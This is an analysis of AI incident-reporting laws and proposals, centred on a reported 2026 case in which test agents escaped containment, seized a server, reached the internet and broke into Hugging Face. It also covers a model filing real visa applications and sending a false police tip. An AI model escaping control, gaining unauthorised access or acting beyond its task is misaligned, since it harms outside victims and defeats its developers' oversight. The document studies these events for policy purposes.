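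The duty to tell a regulator prevented about 11 reports of identity theft per 100,000 people. Kesari's method can't show how the duty did this. Regulators may have warned people or pursued careless companies, or companies may have protected their data better because they might have to report.

The encryption result shows the value of closing loopholes. Many laws exempted encrypted data without covering cases where a thief also took the key, so a company could keep quiet about a breach even when the thief could read the data. The American AI laws have a similar gap, because a developer need not report stolen model weights unless someone is hurt.

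The last row of the table is the most surprising, because one might expect fewer thefts if companies could not excuse themselves from reporting. Perhaps people who receive many notices about trivial breaches begin to ignore them all, although Kesari did not test this. The extra notices may instead have made people more aware of identity theft and so more likely to report it, but Kesari found no strong evidence of that.

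These estimates are limited because many victims never report identity theft, the effects varied between states, and the comparison states matched less closely for the time limit than for most other rules. They are still much stronger evidence than a count of reports, because they measure harm and compare places with and without each rule. The findings apply best to AI incidents whose victims can protect themselves once they know, as a firm can by changing a stolen password. A warning may do much less for people exposed to a biological weapon.

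### Four years of waiting for CIRCIA

The United States long relied on companies to report cyberattacks voluntarily. Attacks on the software supplier SolarWinds and the fuel company Colonial Pipeline raised doubts about how much the government could learn about such attacks, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Congress responded in 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Operators of critical infrastructure will have to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing they have occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours.

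These duties don't begin until CISA issues a final rule. The agency published a draft in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. A lapse in its parent department's funding then delayed meetings with industry in spring 2026 (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November. In the meantime, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

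Much of the delay concerns who must report and what counts as an incident. Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026) lists four criteria in the draft, any one of which would be enough:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
- a serious effect on safety and resilience
- significant disruption to operations
- a significant compromise of a third party

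Words such as "substantial" and "significant" leave a lot open to interpretation. Companies also feared that the definition would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Poireault (2026) found in *US* that key details were still uncertain in late September.

The fear of a flood of reports is reasonable. More than 300,000 organisations are covered, according to the compliance site ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). If one in ten reported a single incident a year, CISA would receive 30,000 reports a year. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that running the system and reviewing the reports would cost the agency billions of dollars over ten years, although they expect the benefits to be far larger. In September 2026, CISA still had hundreds of critical vacancies, though it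 was close to filling them (Geller, 2026).

California avoided this kind of delay by writing its definition of an incident into SB 53, and the law took effect about three months after the governor signed it. But this means Cal OES can't widen the definition when it proves too narrow, as the Hugging Face case suggested it was.

CIRCIA would also leave a gap in AI reporting even if it were in force, because it applies to the organisation that suffers an incident. If an AI agent attacked a power company's network, the law would require the company, but not the agent's developer, to report the attack.

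### The California Report and reporting fatigue

In a report for Governor Newsom, Bommasani and colleagues recommend a government system for reporting harm from AI after release. They argue that it would cost less than many other kinds of regulation, because a company has to do extra work only when something goes wrong. Some of them had already recommended a similar system in a report for a federal advisory committee, so they were not neutral on the question.

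They warn of reporting fatigue when several agencies ask for the same information in different ways. In American cybersecurity, Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal reporting requirements from 22 agencies, some of them duplicates. A frontier developer may soon have to describe one incident separately to California, New York, Illinois and the EU. Each form may be short, but the deadlines differ and all fall in the days when the developer's engineers are busiest. A shared form would help, as would a single point of contact like the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of oil spills, rail accidents and other emergencies and passes them to the right agency.

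Agencies can also receive too many reports. Bommasani and colleagues write that overly broad criteria in other fields have sometimes hidden important reports among unimportant ones, so they suggest starting with a small, tightly defined set of harms. Their concern is plausible, and Kesari's result for low-risk breaches gives it some support. But there are few good measurements of how many serious reports overloaded agencies have missed.

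The narrow definition was meant as a starting point. An agency would study the reports it received, look for gaps in the definition, and perhaps have the authority to widen it. Cal OES lacks that authority. It may also learn little from the reports, because a very narrow definition produces too few of them to reveal those gaps.

Bommasani and colleagues would require reports from developers and invite them from users, much as California's portal now does. They also suggest that developers who test a model thoroughly and publish a summary of the results might be excused from some mandatory reporting. Such an exemption would reward testing, but it seems unwise to apply it to serious incidents, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test.

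### How well the lessons fit frontier AI

Because there are few frontier AI developers, an agency can get to know every company, and it doesn't have to persuade 800 of them to join, as the railway regulator had to. But each company that stays out of a voluntary system matters more. If one of six developers doesn't join, the missing reports may include those on the most capable model.

Confidentiality is also harder to protect when so few companies develop frontier AI. NASA can protect a pilot's identity by removing the name from a report, because thousands of other pilots could have written it. A report about an agent that found an unusual way out of a test environment would identify its developer to anyone in the field, even with the company's name removed. Legal protection from punishment might encourage honest reports more than anonymity would.

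AI also lacks an agreed vocabulary for causes. CISA's new incident form, released in November 2026, uses a standard list of attackers' methods called MITRE ATT&CK. If two companies choose the same entry, analysts can see that their incidents may be connected. AI researchers have not agreed on a comparable classification or on standard ways to investigate an incident. One developer might blame an agent's escape on a badly secured test, while another might blame a similar escape on how it rewarded the model in training. Until a common scheme exists, reports that include the original logs will be more useful than checkbox forms.

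AI models change much faster than aircraft or reactors. A fault in a type of aircraft can remain relevant for decades, whereas a developer may replace a model within months. Reports about AI therefore lose some of their value quickly, and other developers need to hear of a problem soon. Anthropic found its three cases because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search its logs. A yearly summary would have come too late to prompt that search.

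Very large harms are so rare that it is hard to learn from them alone. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.1% a year, the chance of ten years without one would be about 99%. If the annual chance were 1%, it would still be about 90%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore give officials little evidence about which of the two risks they faced.

Near misses can help officials prevent disasters only if both have the same causes. Hospitals can check whether the causes match because they see enough serious harm to compare with their near misses. In AI, officials have to rely on judgement. They would probably learn more about a future loss of control from one agent that falsified its logs than from a thousand wrong chatbot answers. The 300-to-1 estimate from other fields gives them some reason to collect small failures in which a model got past a safeguard that would also have to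 stop a catastrophe, but no reason to collect every minor AI error.

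## Does a heavier reporting duty help a government manage an incident?

A heavier reporting duty would probably help a government warn victims and investigate, but it would do little to stop an incident that the developer notices too late. OpenAI's agents had finished breaking into Hugging Face a week before the company connected them to the attack, so even a report due within 24 hours of that discovery would have come too late to prevent the break-in. A duty to report the earlier warning signs might have helped more. The companies have published the dates of the main events, but no government has managed an AI incident under both a light and a heavy duty, so any claim about what officials would have done with an earlier report is an inference.

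### The stages of an incident

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for companies whose AI agents do things nobody told them to do. It divides a company's work into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. A government's work has different stages because officials usually hear of an incident from someone else.

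| Stage | What a short notice gives officials | What a full report adds | What officials must get elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Nothing, because somebody has already noticed | Signs that help other companies recognise similar events | Incidents that the developer has missed |
| First notice | The date, the model and whom to call | Little that officials need on the first day | Someone on duty to read it |
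| Assessment | Whether the problem continues | The sequence of events and the extent of the damage | Specialists who can judge the account |
| Warning others | The names of known victims | Technical traces that other organisations can look for | Victims whom nobody has identified |
| Containment | Whether the developer has stopped the model | How the model got out, and what the company repaired | Power to order a shutdown |
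| Investigation | A reason to ask the company to keep its logs | The cause, as the company understands it | An independent check |
| Learning | A count of events | Causes that officials can compare across companies | Authority to change the rules |

Reporting helps least with detection. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The police criticised the delay of roughly two months. Replacing California's 15-day deadline with New York's 72 hours would save at most 12 days, and in this case nearly all the delay came before Anthropic knew it had anything to report.

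**Assessment** requires skill that a notice cannot supply. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, and used AI agents to analyse them in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. An agency that demanded full logs might run into the same problem, and would benefit from having a suitable model ready beforehand.

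**Warning others** can take little information. Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens (the codes that let software into an account) and check recent activity before it knew whose model was responsible or whether the attack had affected customers' data. A government could pass on that kind of warning from a one-page notice. A full report is more useful for reaching organisations that don't know they are victims, because it can describe the traces they should look for. Parnes (2026) argued in an opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the federal guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance includes coordination with affected parties among its ten practices, but all ten are voluntary.

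The developer does most of the **containment**. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI shut down six workloads that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down everything that used that family of models, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version. No outside agency could have done this work. A legal power to order a shutdown would matter if a company refused to act or misjudged the danger. The European Commission has such a power. California does not, though in November its governor proposed one for emergencies.

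A full report helps most with investigation and learning. The federal guidance asks companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did and find the root cause. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons among developers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had to ask OpenAI publicly to release details for others in the industry to study, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reported.

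### Deadlines that start at discovery

Suppose a reporting duty had applied to the Hugging Face break-in, and that OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it linked its own agents to the attack. The intrusion had ended a week earlier, on 13 July.

| Deadline | Where it comes from | Report due | Time since the intrusion ended | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | American state laws, for imminent danger to life | 21 July | 8 days | OpenAI publicly named its models |
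| 72 hours | New York and Illinois | 23 July | 10 days | OpenAI reported shutting down that family of models |
| 5 days | EU Code, for serious cybersecurity breaches | 25 July | 12 days | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model |
| 15 days | California | 4 August | 22 days | Hugging Face had published a detailed reconstruction and corrected it |

None of these deadlines could have stopped the intrusion. OpenAI's security team received its first relevant alert on 19 July, but counting from then would make each deadline only a day earlier.

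A fast report could still have been useful, because the danger had not entirely passed. On 19 July agents running on another unreleased model found signing-key material left over from the earlier activity. They used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's research systems, then created connections that may have exposed part of those systems to the internet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also collected dozens of keys to outside services. By 21 July Hugging Face had begun replacing its credentials, but an official who knew about those keys that day could have asked whether anyone else needed a warning.

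However, OpenAI made its public statement on the same day a 24-hour report would have been due, so the report would have helped officials only if it added something to the statement, such as the names of other affected organisations. By 4 August a report could have described the attack much better, but it would have been of little use for an urgent warning.

### Reporting the earlier warning signs

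OpenAI's staff noticed parts of the problem three times before the break-in. If each occasion had started a clock, these reports would have been due:

| Warning sign | 24 hours | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: a team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | 27 May | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: an alert led responders to agents in a hacking test | 28 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
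| 5 July: responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server | 6 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |

The agents first extracted credentials from Hugging Face's systems late on Friday 10 July, California time. The length of the deadline therefore matters much more for these earlier events than it does after discovery of the attack. With a 15-day deadline, OpenAI could have waited until the middle of the attack to report the June alert, and until a week after it ended to report the captured server. With a five-day deadline, the report about the server would have been due on Friday afternoon, less than nine hours before the agents got in.

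A 72-hour report about the server would have given officials a little over two days. In an honest report, OpenAI might have explained that agents in a hacking test had seized a server that supplies software to its experiments. The company had taken the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used and reported the flaw to the maker of the server's software. It had restarted the tests on 7 July.

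Many officials would have found that reassuring. To prevent the break-in, someone would have had to doubt the repair, ask whether the agents could escape by another route, and get OpenAI to pause the tests before the weekend. The agents did find another route, through a previously unknown flaw, and were back on the internet nearly 20 hours before a 72-hour report would have been due. OpenAI's responders knew far more than any official would have learned from the report, and they had let the tests resume. An agency with experienced evaluators, staff on call and the power to pause a test might have intervened, but Cal OES had no power to pause tests and very few staff for frontier AI.

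In hindsight, the activity in May gave Hugging Face a better chance to prepare. On 26 May agents found six Hugging Face users' access tokens that were already exposed on the internet. They used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a program there that relayed their web traffic. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July attack, but that attack also relied on exposed Hugging Face tokens. If OpenAI had traced the May activity at the time and told Hugging Face, the platform would have had more than six weeks to cancel exposed tokens and watch for similar behaviour. It is unclear whether the team that saw agents reach the internet knew about the tokens.

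In this version of events, the useful warning goes from one company to another. A government would help mainly by passing a law that requires the developer to look for affected outsiders and tell them. A report to an agency would be a useful backup if the developer did not know how to reach a victim.

A duty to report warning signs could also help teams inside the company share information. An employee who had to write an official report in July would have had a reason to ask other teams what they had seen, and might have learned of the agents' message board. But a hurried employee might have described only the server fault. OpenAI believes that the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If the company's assessment of its own system is right, better monitoring would have given more useful warning than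 a five-day report.

The federal guidance's definition of a control incident could serve as the trigger for such a duty. It covers any incident in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody directed and that compromise limits or security measures its operator imposed, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The captured server fits this definition well, and the unauthorised internet access in May probably does too. The guidance also defines near misses as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

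The word "significant" is open to interpretation, and the guidance lists severity scores as future work. Without an agreed scale, one developer might report every agent that opens a forbidden web page while another reports only captured servers. An agency as small as those described earlier could quickly fall behind if most developers took the broader view.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, support the case for a reporting duty that covers internal tests. They attribute the July failure to how OpenAI deployed and contained its models, and say that regulators concerned with the terms of public release give this too little attention. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so a duty that began at release would not have covered it.

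### Mistakes, time and secrecy

Early reports are often wrong or incomplete even when the writer is careful. On 16 July Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal datasets. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company's reconstruction of 27 July added findings about customers' content, and later edits corrected the stated length of the campaign and the description of the datasets. On 30 July the company corrected its account of an outside test system that the agents had used, which an unknown third party had set up. An official who acted on the earlier version might have questioned the wrong organisation. Dubach thinks the first notice expressed the right level of certainty, because Hugging Face made clear that it was still assessing the effects.

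It would make sense for the law to require a company to separate what it has confirmed from what it suspects, and to penalise it for failing to correct an error once it knows of one. Punishing every early mistake would encourage companies to delay reporting until they were sure. Some penalty is still needed, because companies could be careless if the law excused every mistake.

Writing a report also takes time from the people trying to end the incident. Suppose a full account takes 60 hours of engineers' work. If it were due within 72 hours, two engineers would have to spend ten hours a day on it throughout the most urgent period. A manager could write a one-page notice in an hour or two after talking to those engineers. OpenAI published its technical report 37 days after it traced the attack, which suggests how long a thorough account of a complicated incident can take.

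Lawyers may slow a report further. Hoefer points out that a candid report can show when a company discovered a failure and what its engineers knew, which is as useful to prosecutors and plaintiffs as to people trying to prevent the next incident. A company that expects a lawsuit therefore has a reason to write as little as the law allows. GovAI recommends testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and frankly. These arrangements would have to let victims still seek compensation, or they would reduce companies' legal risk at victims' expense.

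Confidentiality rules can also keep a report from the people who could use it. CalMatters (2025) reported that in California even legislators and the governor may receive incident reports with trade secrets removed. A description of how an agent escaped may well count as a trade secret, yet another company could need it to check its own systems. An agency could rewrite the technical lesson without the company's name or product details, if it had someone who understood the original report.

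### A short notice first and a full account later

Officials need some facts quickly and others accurately, so a law can require them at different times. OpenAI voluntarily followed this pattern in its public statements, publishing an update on 29 July about its outside advisers and reviewers between its first statement and its full technical report. The EU Code's commitments include a similar sequence, and American nuclear operators have long reported by telephone before submitting a written report.

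A useful first notice of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July might have fitted on one page. It would have given the basic facts, listed other organisations whose accounts the agents had used, and marked what OpenAI did not yet know. An update two weeks later could have corrected those facts and described the repairs. The full account could have waited until late August, as long as OpenAI kept its logs until then.

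For the captured server, a short notice on 8 July would have been enough, with a full report only if an official asked for one. The notice would have taken OpenAI very little effort. It would have given a capable agency a chance to ask about the resumed tests and left a dated record for investigators after the break-in.

Staged reporting creates more work, because a company must file more than once and officials must notice when a promised update doesn't arrive. If nobody at the agency follows up, a company can send the first notice and skip the rest, and officials never find out why the incident happened.

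### Response plans and exercises

The White House began to build a federal reporting process in October 2026. Its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for laboratories to report breaches and other incidents.

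But the task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Its instruction is more like a demand from an important customer than a legal duty, and a developer that stayed silent would not be breaking a reporting law. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

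Anthropic did report one such case to the federal government. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but it found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to Hoefer. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. The case fits the new federal definition of a control incident even though nobody hacked anything, so a process designed only for cyberattacks would probably miss it.

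The NIST, NSA and CISA guidance is the most detailed published American plan for this kind of event, and it is mainly for companies. It advises them to agree on signs of an incident in advance, practise their response, give victims a way to contact them, and work with outside auditors. It also recommends ways to block or stop agents quickly. According to Hoefer, it also sets up channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies. A company that followed the guidance could send a better report, but the agencies would still need their own staff and procedures to handle it.

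The federal government has also rehearsed its response to an AI incident. In June 2024, CISA gathered more than 50 experts from agencies and companies at a Microsoft office in Virginia for its first such exercise. According to SecurityWeek, the exercise aimed to find ways to share information about incidents involving AI systems, assess the participants' response procedures, and identify improvements.

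The exercise concerned incidents that endanger an AI system, other systems that it enables or creates, or information stored on them. The Hugging Face break-in fits that description poorly, because the AI system was the intruder and its victim was an unrelated company. Agencies that practice with a damaged AI system would still learn whom to call, but not necessarily how to find the developer of an unknown agent or decide whether a hacking test should continue.

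A more suitable exercise could use the 2026 dates. Officials would first receive only a notice about a captured server on a Wednesday, then a victim's report of an unidentified agent the following week, and finally the developer's admission. Observers could record how long each agency took to connect the three, then repeat the exercise with a fuller first report. Comparing the two runs would offer some direct evidence about whether heavier reports lead to better decisions, which real incidents have not yet supplied. However, participants in an exercise expect an emergency, and so tend to respond faster than people on an ordinary working day.

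California has a channel for reports but apparently no published plan for using them. Its reporting portal appears on Cal OES's page for the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, which also handles ordinary cyber threats. The page describes what developers can submit but not what officials will do next. In August, the Governor of California (2026) called the centre the state's hub for coordinating incidents and announced a new AI-focused defence programme there. Cal OES was still writing its procedures for AI incidents then, and it does not appear to have published them since.

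Placing the portal with the cybersecurity centre makes sense for an event like the Hugging Face break-in, because its staff already deal with intrusions and infrastructure operators. Those staff may be less prepared for a model that deceives its developer without attacking anyone, or one that helps a user make a poison.

### Sharing between agencies and countries

In the United States, an incident report may have to pass through several agencies before it reaches someone who can act. If an AI agent used an unknown software flaw, CISA could warn other users of that software. If the incident looked like a crime, the FBI could investigate. CAISI could test the model. SB 53 sets no deadline for passing reports on to federal agencies. Cal OES could reduce delays by agreeing in advance which federal office receives each kind of report, and by naming people at each office who will answer outside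 working hours.

Sharing across borders is harder. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows, but does not require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries where necessary. They must first have an arrangement with the other country that guarantees adequate confidentiality, and the exchange must comply with relevant international and trade agreements. The article refers to regulatory authorities, a term that fits New York's financial regulator better than it fits testing bodies such as CAISSI or the UK AI Security Institute.

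California's sharing clause does not cover foreign governments, so officials in Brussels and Sacramento might have been unable to compare OpenAI's confidential reports about the same agents. The simplest remedy may be to ask the developer for permission to share the reports, because a company that has already sent similar ones to both sets of officials has little left to keep secret from either. The developer would have a reason to refuse if it had told them different things.

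## Which new reporting duties are proposed, and who would carry them out?

Since June 2026, lawmakers and developers have proposed reporting duties that would cover many more events than American law does now, but they have worked out much less about who would read the reports. None of these duties is in force. California's governor has given orders to state agencies and recommended new laws. Members of Congress have put forward four bills that would require developers to disclose more to the federal government. The proposals differ in what triggers a report, how fast and detailed it must be, what officials may do with it, and what staff and money they provide.

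### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53, a law it had not supported until the governor signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. OpenAI would count conduct as a serious incident only if it might get past an outside organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information.

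That trigger would cover the Hugging Face break-in and the hypothetical stolen-password case, because it does not require anyone to be injured. It would probably not cover the German wiki, which anyone could edit, or the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. It would also not cover the theft of a developer's own model weights.

The duty to monitor may be the most useful part of the request, because a company can only report what it notices. According to The Next Web, however, the request included no shorter deadline, no new powers for Cal OES and no funding.

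Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed OpenAI's request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. The journalist Pranav Dixit was more cynical, noting that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and take credit for slowing them down. These two views are compatible. OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, and in November the governor was still recommending wider incident reporting.

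### California's order and recommendations

Governor Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September telling state agencies to develop AI safety rules (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order convened experts to recommend changes to the state's laws and advise on how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model. It also required agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405, the two signed laws on independent assessors and auditors. Because the order directs state agencies, it did not itself add to what developers must report.

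California published its recommendations on 18 November. The Governor proposed that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, that independent organisations test models throughout training and use, and that companies report more incidents. Under the proposals, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

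The main proposals would almost certainly need new legislation. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so a new governor will have to decide whether to support them. The announcement does not define the wider reporting trigger or give a deadline, a budget or a number of posts. Cal OES has two posts for SB 53. Staffing matters particularly for the shutdown power, because someone has to judge, perhaps at night and from an incomplete report, whether a danger justifies cutting off a model that millions of people use.

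The Carnegie Endowment's report, published eight days earlier, focuses more on making the existing law work. Ziosi and co-authors describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, under which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. They argue that a law that produces evidence helps with two problems: acting too soon may lock in bad rules, and waiting leaves the public exposed to serious risks.

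The Carnegie paper recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure that government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. It also calls for careful choices about which companies the law covers and how much detail frameworks must contain. California could make some of these choices without a new law. But SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to demand a fuller account of an incident, so better implementation alone can't supply all the information the paper calls for.

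### Moran's seven-day report

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed a federal duty that deals only with reporting. Under the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would choose which developers and models to cover, mainly by what the models can do. Those developers would have to report:

- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to escape human control, for example by deceiving its operators, resisting shutdown or gaining unauthorised access to systems
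- unauthorised access to model weights, or an attempted theft that had a credible chance of success
- capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks, or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- an unprompted ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, if the developer has reason to think this could seriously affect public safety or national security
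- near misses that only luck prevented from becoming serious

Commerce could add other events by regulation. None of these triggers requires harm, whereas three of the four categories in the state laws do. A developer would have to report even an unused dangerous capability, which the state laws do not treat as an incident.

The bill also exempts less testing from reporting than California's law does. A developer could leave out behaviour that it elicited solely through a test designed for that purpose, but only if the model was not in production use and the behaviour did not indicate what the model would do in production.

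The near-miss clause covers only harm that failed to occur for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards, such as a user's lack of skill. A dangerous request that a filter blocked at the last moment would not count. This limits the number of reports, but officials would learn less about safeguards that only just worked.

A developer would have seven days to report an event after it knew or reasonably believed that the event had occurred. If OpenAI's seven days had started with the alert of 27 June, its report would have been due on 4 July, six days before agents took the first credentials from Hugging Face. If they had started with the captured server on 5 July, the report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. Commerce would have to set a shorter deadline for imminent or continuing dangers.

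The report would have to describe the event in detail, including any known cause or failed safeguard, and developers would send updates as they learned more. The required contents do not include the names of outside victims. Commerce could add them, and should, because officials need those names to warn anyone.

The Commerce Department, rather than the developer, would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. Unless the developer had a shorter deadline for reporting, those members might learn of the danger nine days after the company did.

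### What officials could do with the report

Moran's bill would give Commerce strong powers to obtain information but strictly limit how that information could be used against the company. Commerce could inspect records, issue subpoenas, take sworn testimony and impose fines of up to $2 million per violation. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so hiding an incident for 30 days could cost a company up to $60 million.

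Nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer in court, and no government could use it to regulate or penalise the developer. Officials could still use it to reduce a danger or to punish a failure to report properly. They could also take action over the incident itself if they obtained their evidence independently.

This is one answer to the legal risk that Hoefer saw in candid reports. In the stolen-password case, the developer could explain exactly how its controls had failed without giving that explanation to the software firm's lawyers. The firm could still sue if it had independent evidence, but it would be hard to decide what counts as independent. A prosecutor who had read the report would know which server logs to demand, and the developer would probably argue that this knowledge came from the report.

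### Who would read Moran's reports?

The bill would give Commerce only 180 days to decide which models to cover, issue guidelines and set up procedures to protect sensitive information, and it provides no staff or money for this work. CISA has not finished its cyber-incident rule after more than four years.

The first trigger alone could produce a lot of work. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of five developers reported one attempt to get around a safeguard every week. Commerce would receive 260 reports a year. At 40 hours each, studying them all would take 10,400 hours a year, which would require about nine people with 1,200 hours available each. Under the bill, Commerce must limit duplication and undue burden, so it might be able to require short notices for minor events. But as written, the bill requires a detailed description in every report.

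Moran thought a separate reporting bill could win bipartisan support and pass faster than a broad AI law (PYMNTS, *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents*, 2026). The bill, H.R. 9477, has one Republican sponsor and was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). Committees approved 11 other AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

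### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Three broader bills would combine disclosure with government power to block dangerous models. Each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and require evaluations of advanced models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a survey for the AI newsletter *Transformer* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None had become law by 4 December.

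**The FRONTIER Act** grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, but it left out models that deceive their developers. The draft would therefore have covered the theft of weights better than the state laws do, but not deception, the only category in those laws that can apply before anyone is harmed.

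Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a 72-hour reporting deadline, down from 15 days in the June draft, and four kinds of reportable incident, three of which do not require any harm to have occurred. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

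The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. Developers would therefore have to disclose information when they planned a release. A company that answered questions badly could lose its chance to sell the product, which is a stronger incentive than most fines. However, the approval requirement alone would not ensure that officials learned of a break-in during an internal test months earlier.

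**The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. The sponsors' outline also includes mandatory incident reports, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs and Don Beyer are Democrats and Celeste Maloy is a Republican, so it is the only one of the three proposals with formal support from both parties.

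An evaluator based at OpenAI might have heard about the June alert without waiting for a report. But the arrangement needs many skilled people. Putting six evaluators at each of five developers would take 30 people, not far short of the 38 on the EU AI Office's whole safety team. The evaluators would also need some protection against becoming too friendly with the developers' staff.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, most duties would begin on 1 September 2028, but the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately. If incident reporting is among the delayed duties, the government could stop a dangerous model long before companies had to report the danger. Congress could fix this by requiring short notices from the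 first day and leaving the detailed standards for later.

| Proposal and status | What triggers disclosure | Speed and detail | What officials could do | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August request (proposal) | Conduct that could breach an outsider's security and confidential data, including during training | No reported change to SB 53 | No reported change to SB 53 | None reported |
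| California's November recommendations (proposal) | Wider than SB 53, not yet defined | Not yet defined | Order an emergency shutdown | No figures announced; independent organisations would test models |
| Moran's bill (introduced) | Evasion of control, weight theft, dangerous capabilities, some near misses | 7 days, detailed, with updates | Inspect, subpoena and fine, but not use the report against the developer | None |
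| FRONTIER Act (introduced in July, since revised) | Four kinds of incident, three without harm, in the July version | 72 hours in the July version | Block dangerous models | Regulator in Commerce; independent organisations would verify |
| MONITOR Act (introduced) | A planned release | Before release | Refuse approval | Regulator in Commerce; independent organisations would verify |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Incidents; planned internal or external use | Tests before use | Block release, order a halt, fine | Regulator in Commerce; government evaluators inside companies |

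### What happens when the evaluator misses its deadline?

A law that requires an evaluation before release must also specify what happens if the agency doesn't finish in time. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal framework would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, within a period fixed by law. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked people or equipment, developers "should be permitted to deploy without penalty".

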